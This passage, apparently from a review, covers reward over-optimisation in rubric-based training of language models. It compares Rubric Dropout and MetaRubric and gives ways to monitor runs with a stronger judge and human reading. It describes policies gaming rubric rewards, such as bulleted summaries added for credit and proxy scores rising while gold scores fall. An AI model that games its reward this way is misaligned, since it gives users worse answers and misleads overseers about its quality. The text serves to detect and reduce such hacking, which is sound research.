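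The repaired rubrics identified the better answer in 77.1% of test pairs, compared with 70.1% for the simplest generated rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. When Yang and colleagues trained three small policies with each kind of rubric, the repaired ones gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, though the lead was usually modest. On Arena-Hard with an adjustment for style, Qwen3-4B rose from 72.0% to 75.6%, while the next best method reached 74.0%. Yang and colleagues didn't track reward against quality during training, so these results are only indirect evidence of less over-optimisation. Repairing each rubric takes several model calls per round.

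*Rubric Dropout* leaves a random share of the criteria out of the reward at each training step, which requires no extra computation. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria so that the comparison stays fair. A policy that adds a bulleted summary to every answer to satisfy "well-organised" then gets no credit for it on many steps.

On average, dropout still favours the same answers. If each criterion is kept with probability $1-f$, the expected advantage before normalisation is $1-f$ times the original. Dropout adds noise, mostly for answers whose advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion. The paper suggests that this slows the learning of shortcuts, but presents the idea as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

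The table gives gold scores for an 8-billion-parameter policy, from a stronger judge on questions and criteria not used in training.

| Criteria left out | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Stopping the science run without dropout at its peak would have given 67.5, about ten points more than the best dropout run averaged late in training. The medical gains may be noise. The largest, 3.0 points with a 4-billion-parameter policy, disappeared when the researchers repeated the run (26.2 the first time and 23.1 the second, against 23.2 without dropout). The science gains for the larger policy are too big to dismiss as noise, although they come from single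 runs.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout, because one copy can keep rewarding a shortcut when the other is dropped. With 50% dropout, two copies dropped independently are both absent only a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together. It raised the late gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the 2.8 comes from a comparison with the weaker of the two repeated runs.

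Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, adapt the rubric to the policy's current mistakes. They show that judges often give credit for missing content. From 1,000 answers that a judge had marked as correct, they deleted everything that met a given criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. Their method therefore has the judge score separately whether the answer satisfies the criterion, contains the required content and is supported by evidence, and uses only the lowest score.

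In Fan and Yoon's method, the weights shift after each stage of training towards the groups of criteria that the policy still fails. A language model also rewrites one unclear criterion, for example from "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". Fan and Yoon accept the new wording only if it keeps the original requirement and makes the judge agree more closely with a reference panel on held-out answers. Without these checks, the rubric could drift towards whatever the policy already does.

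Training with MetaRubric instead of ordinary GRPO raised three policies' accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, by 6.0 to 20.4 points. However, Dr. GRPO, which modifies the training algorithm instead of the rubric, came within 0.4 to 1.8 points of MetaRubric. The rubric changes may therefore matter less than the comparison with ordinary GRPO suggests, especially as each result comes from a single run.

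Training a new policy with the final rubric recovered only 5.0% of the gain on the hard version of HealthBench and 20.7% on a dental X-ray benchmark. Both results were worse than ordinary GRPO with the initial rubric. Fan and Yoon suggest that criteria adapted to the mistakes a policy makes late in training are less useful at the start. If so, a developer couldn't simply reuse the final rubric for another model.

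### Monitoring a training run

Over-optimisation can still occur with any of these methods, so a developer needs a measure of quality that is not part of the reward. *Rubric Dropout* uses a stronger judge from a different model family to score the policy every 20 steps on separate prompts. This judge costs 20 times as much per token as the training judge, which is affordable for occasional checks but not for scoring every training answer. If the stronger judge's score (the gold score) falls while the training judge's score (the proxy score) rises, that is a warning sign. The size of the gap between the two scores matters less, because a judge that is always strict produces a gap without any hacking.

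Comparing individual verdicts helps to locate the problem. At step 600 of the ordinary medical run, the training judge credited the policy with meeting 87.7% of the criteria, but the stronger judge rejected almost half of those credits. The training judge rarely rejected a criterion that the stronger judge accepted. The policy did worst at taking the person's context into account, where the stronger judge accepted only 31.3%.

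The stronger judge may share some of the training judge's preferences, so people should also read some of the answers. If a fault affects 5% of answers, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. If it affects 0.5%, the same chance requires about 600 answers. It is therefore better to read both random answers and the highest-scoring ones, where errors that inflate the score are more common. Readers need enough time and expertise to check facts, because the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed more errors when the text sounded confident.

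Developers should also measure the attributes they are not training on. A developer who trains a medical policy on clarity, for example, should at least track accuracy, coverage and length, and decide in advance how large a drop in any of them will stop the run. Separate scorers are safer for this than one model that gives several scores, because its score for one attribute can be affected by another, as happened with ProbeRM.

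Reward-model benchmarks predict the quality of the trained policy better than they predict when it will start to decline. When Yang and colleagues compared five ways of generating rubrics, the order by accuracy on answer pairs was close to the order of the Qwen3-4B policies on style-adjusted Arena-Hard, and the same method came first in both. By contrast, the scorer that also trained on text generation did better than a plain one on RewardBench in Zhang and colleagues' tests, yet its gold score fell under best-of-n. (The scorers in those two tests had learned from different data.)

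Rare errors like the invented NHS update hardly affect a benchmark average. HARVE's benchmark of deliberately flawed answers is more revealing. One scorer preferred the good answer 74% of the time overall, but only 21% when the flaw was a missing caveat. However, Liu and colleagues didn't test whether results on this benchmark predict over-optimisation.

A more direct test is to run best-of-n on stored answers before training and measure the gold score as n increases. This shows the n at which the gold score starts to fall for a particular scorer and policy, as long as the policy already writes the faulty answers often enough for them to appear in the samples.
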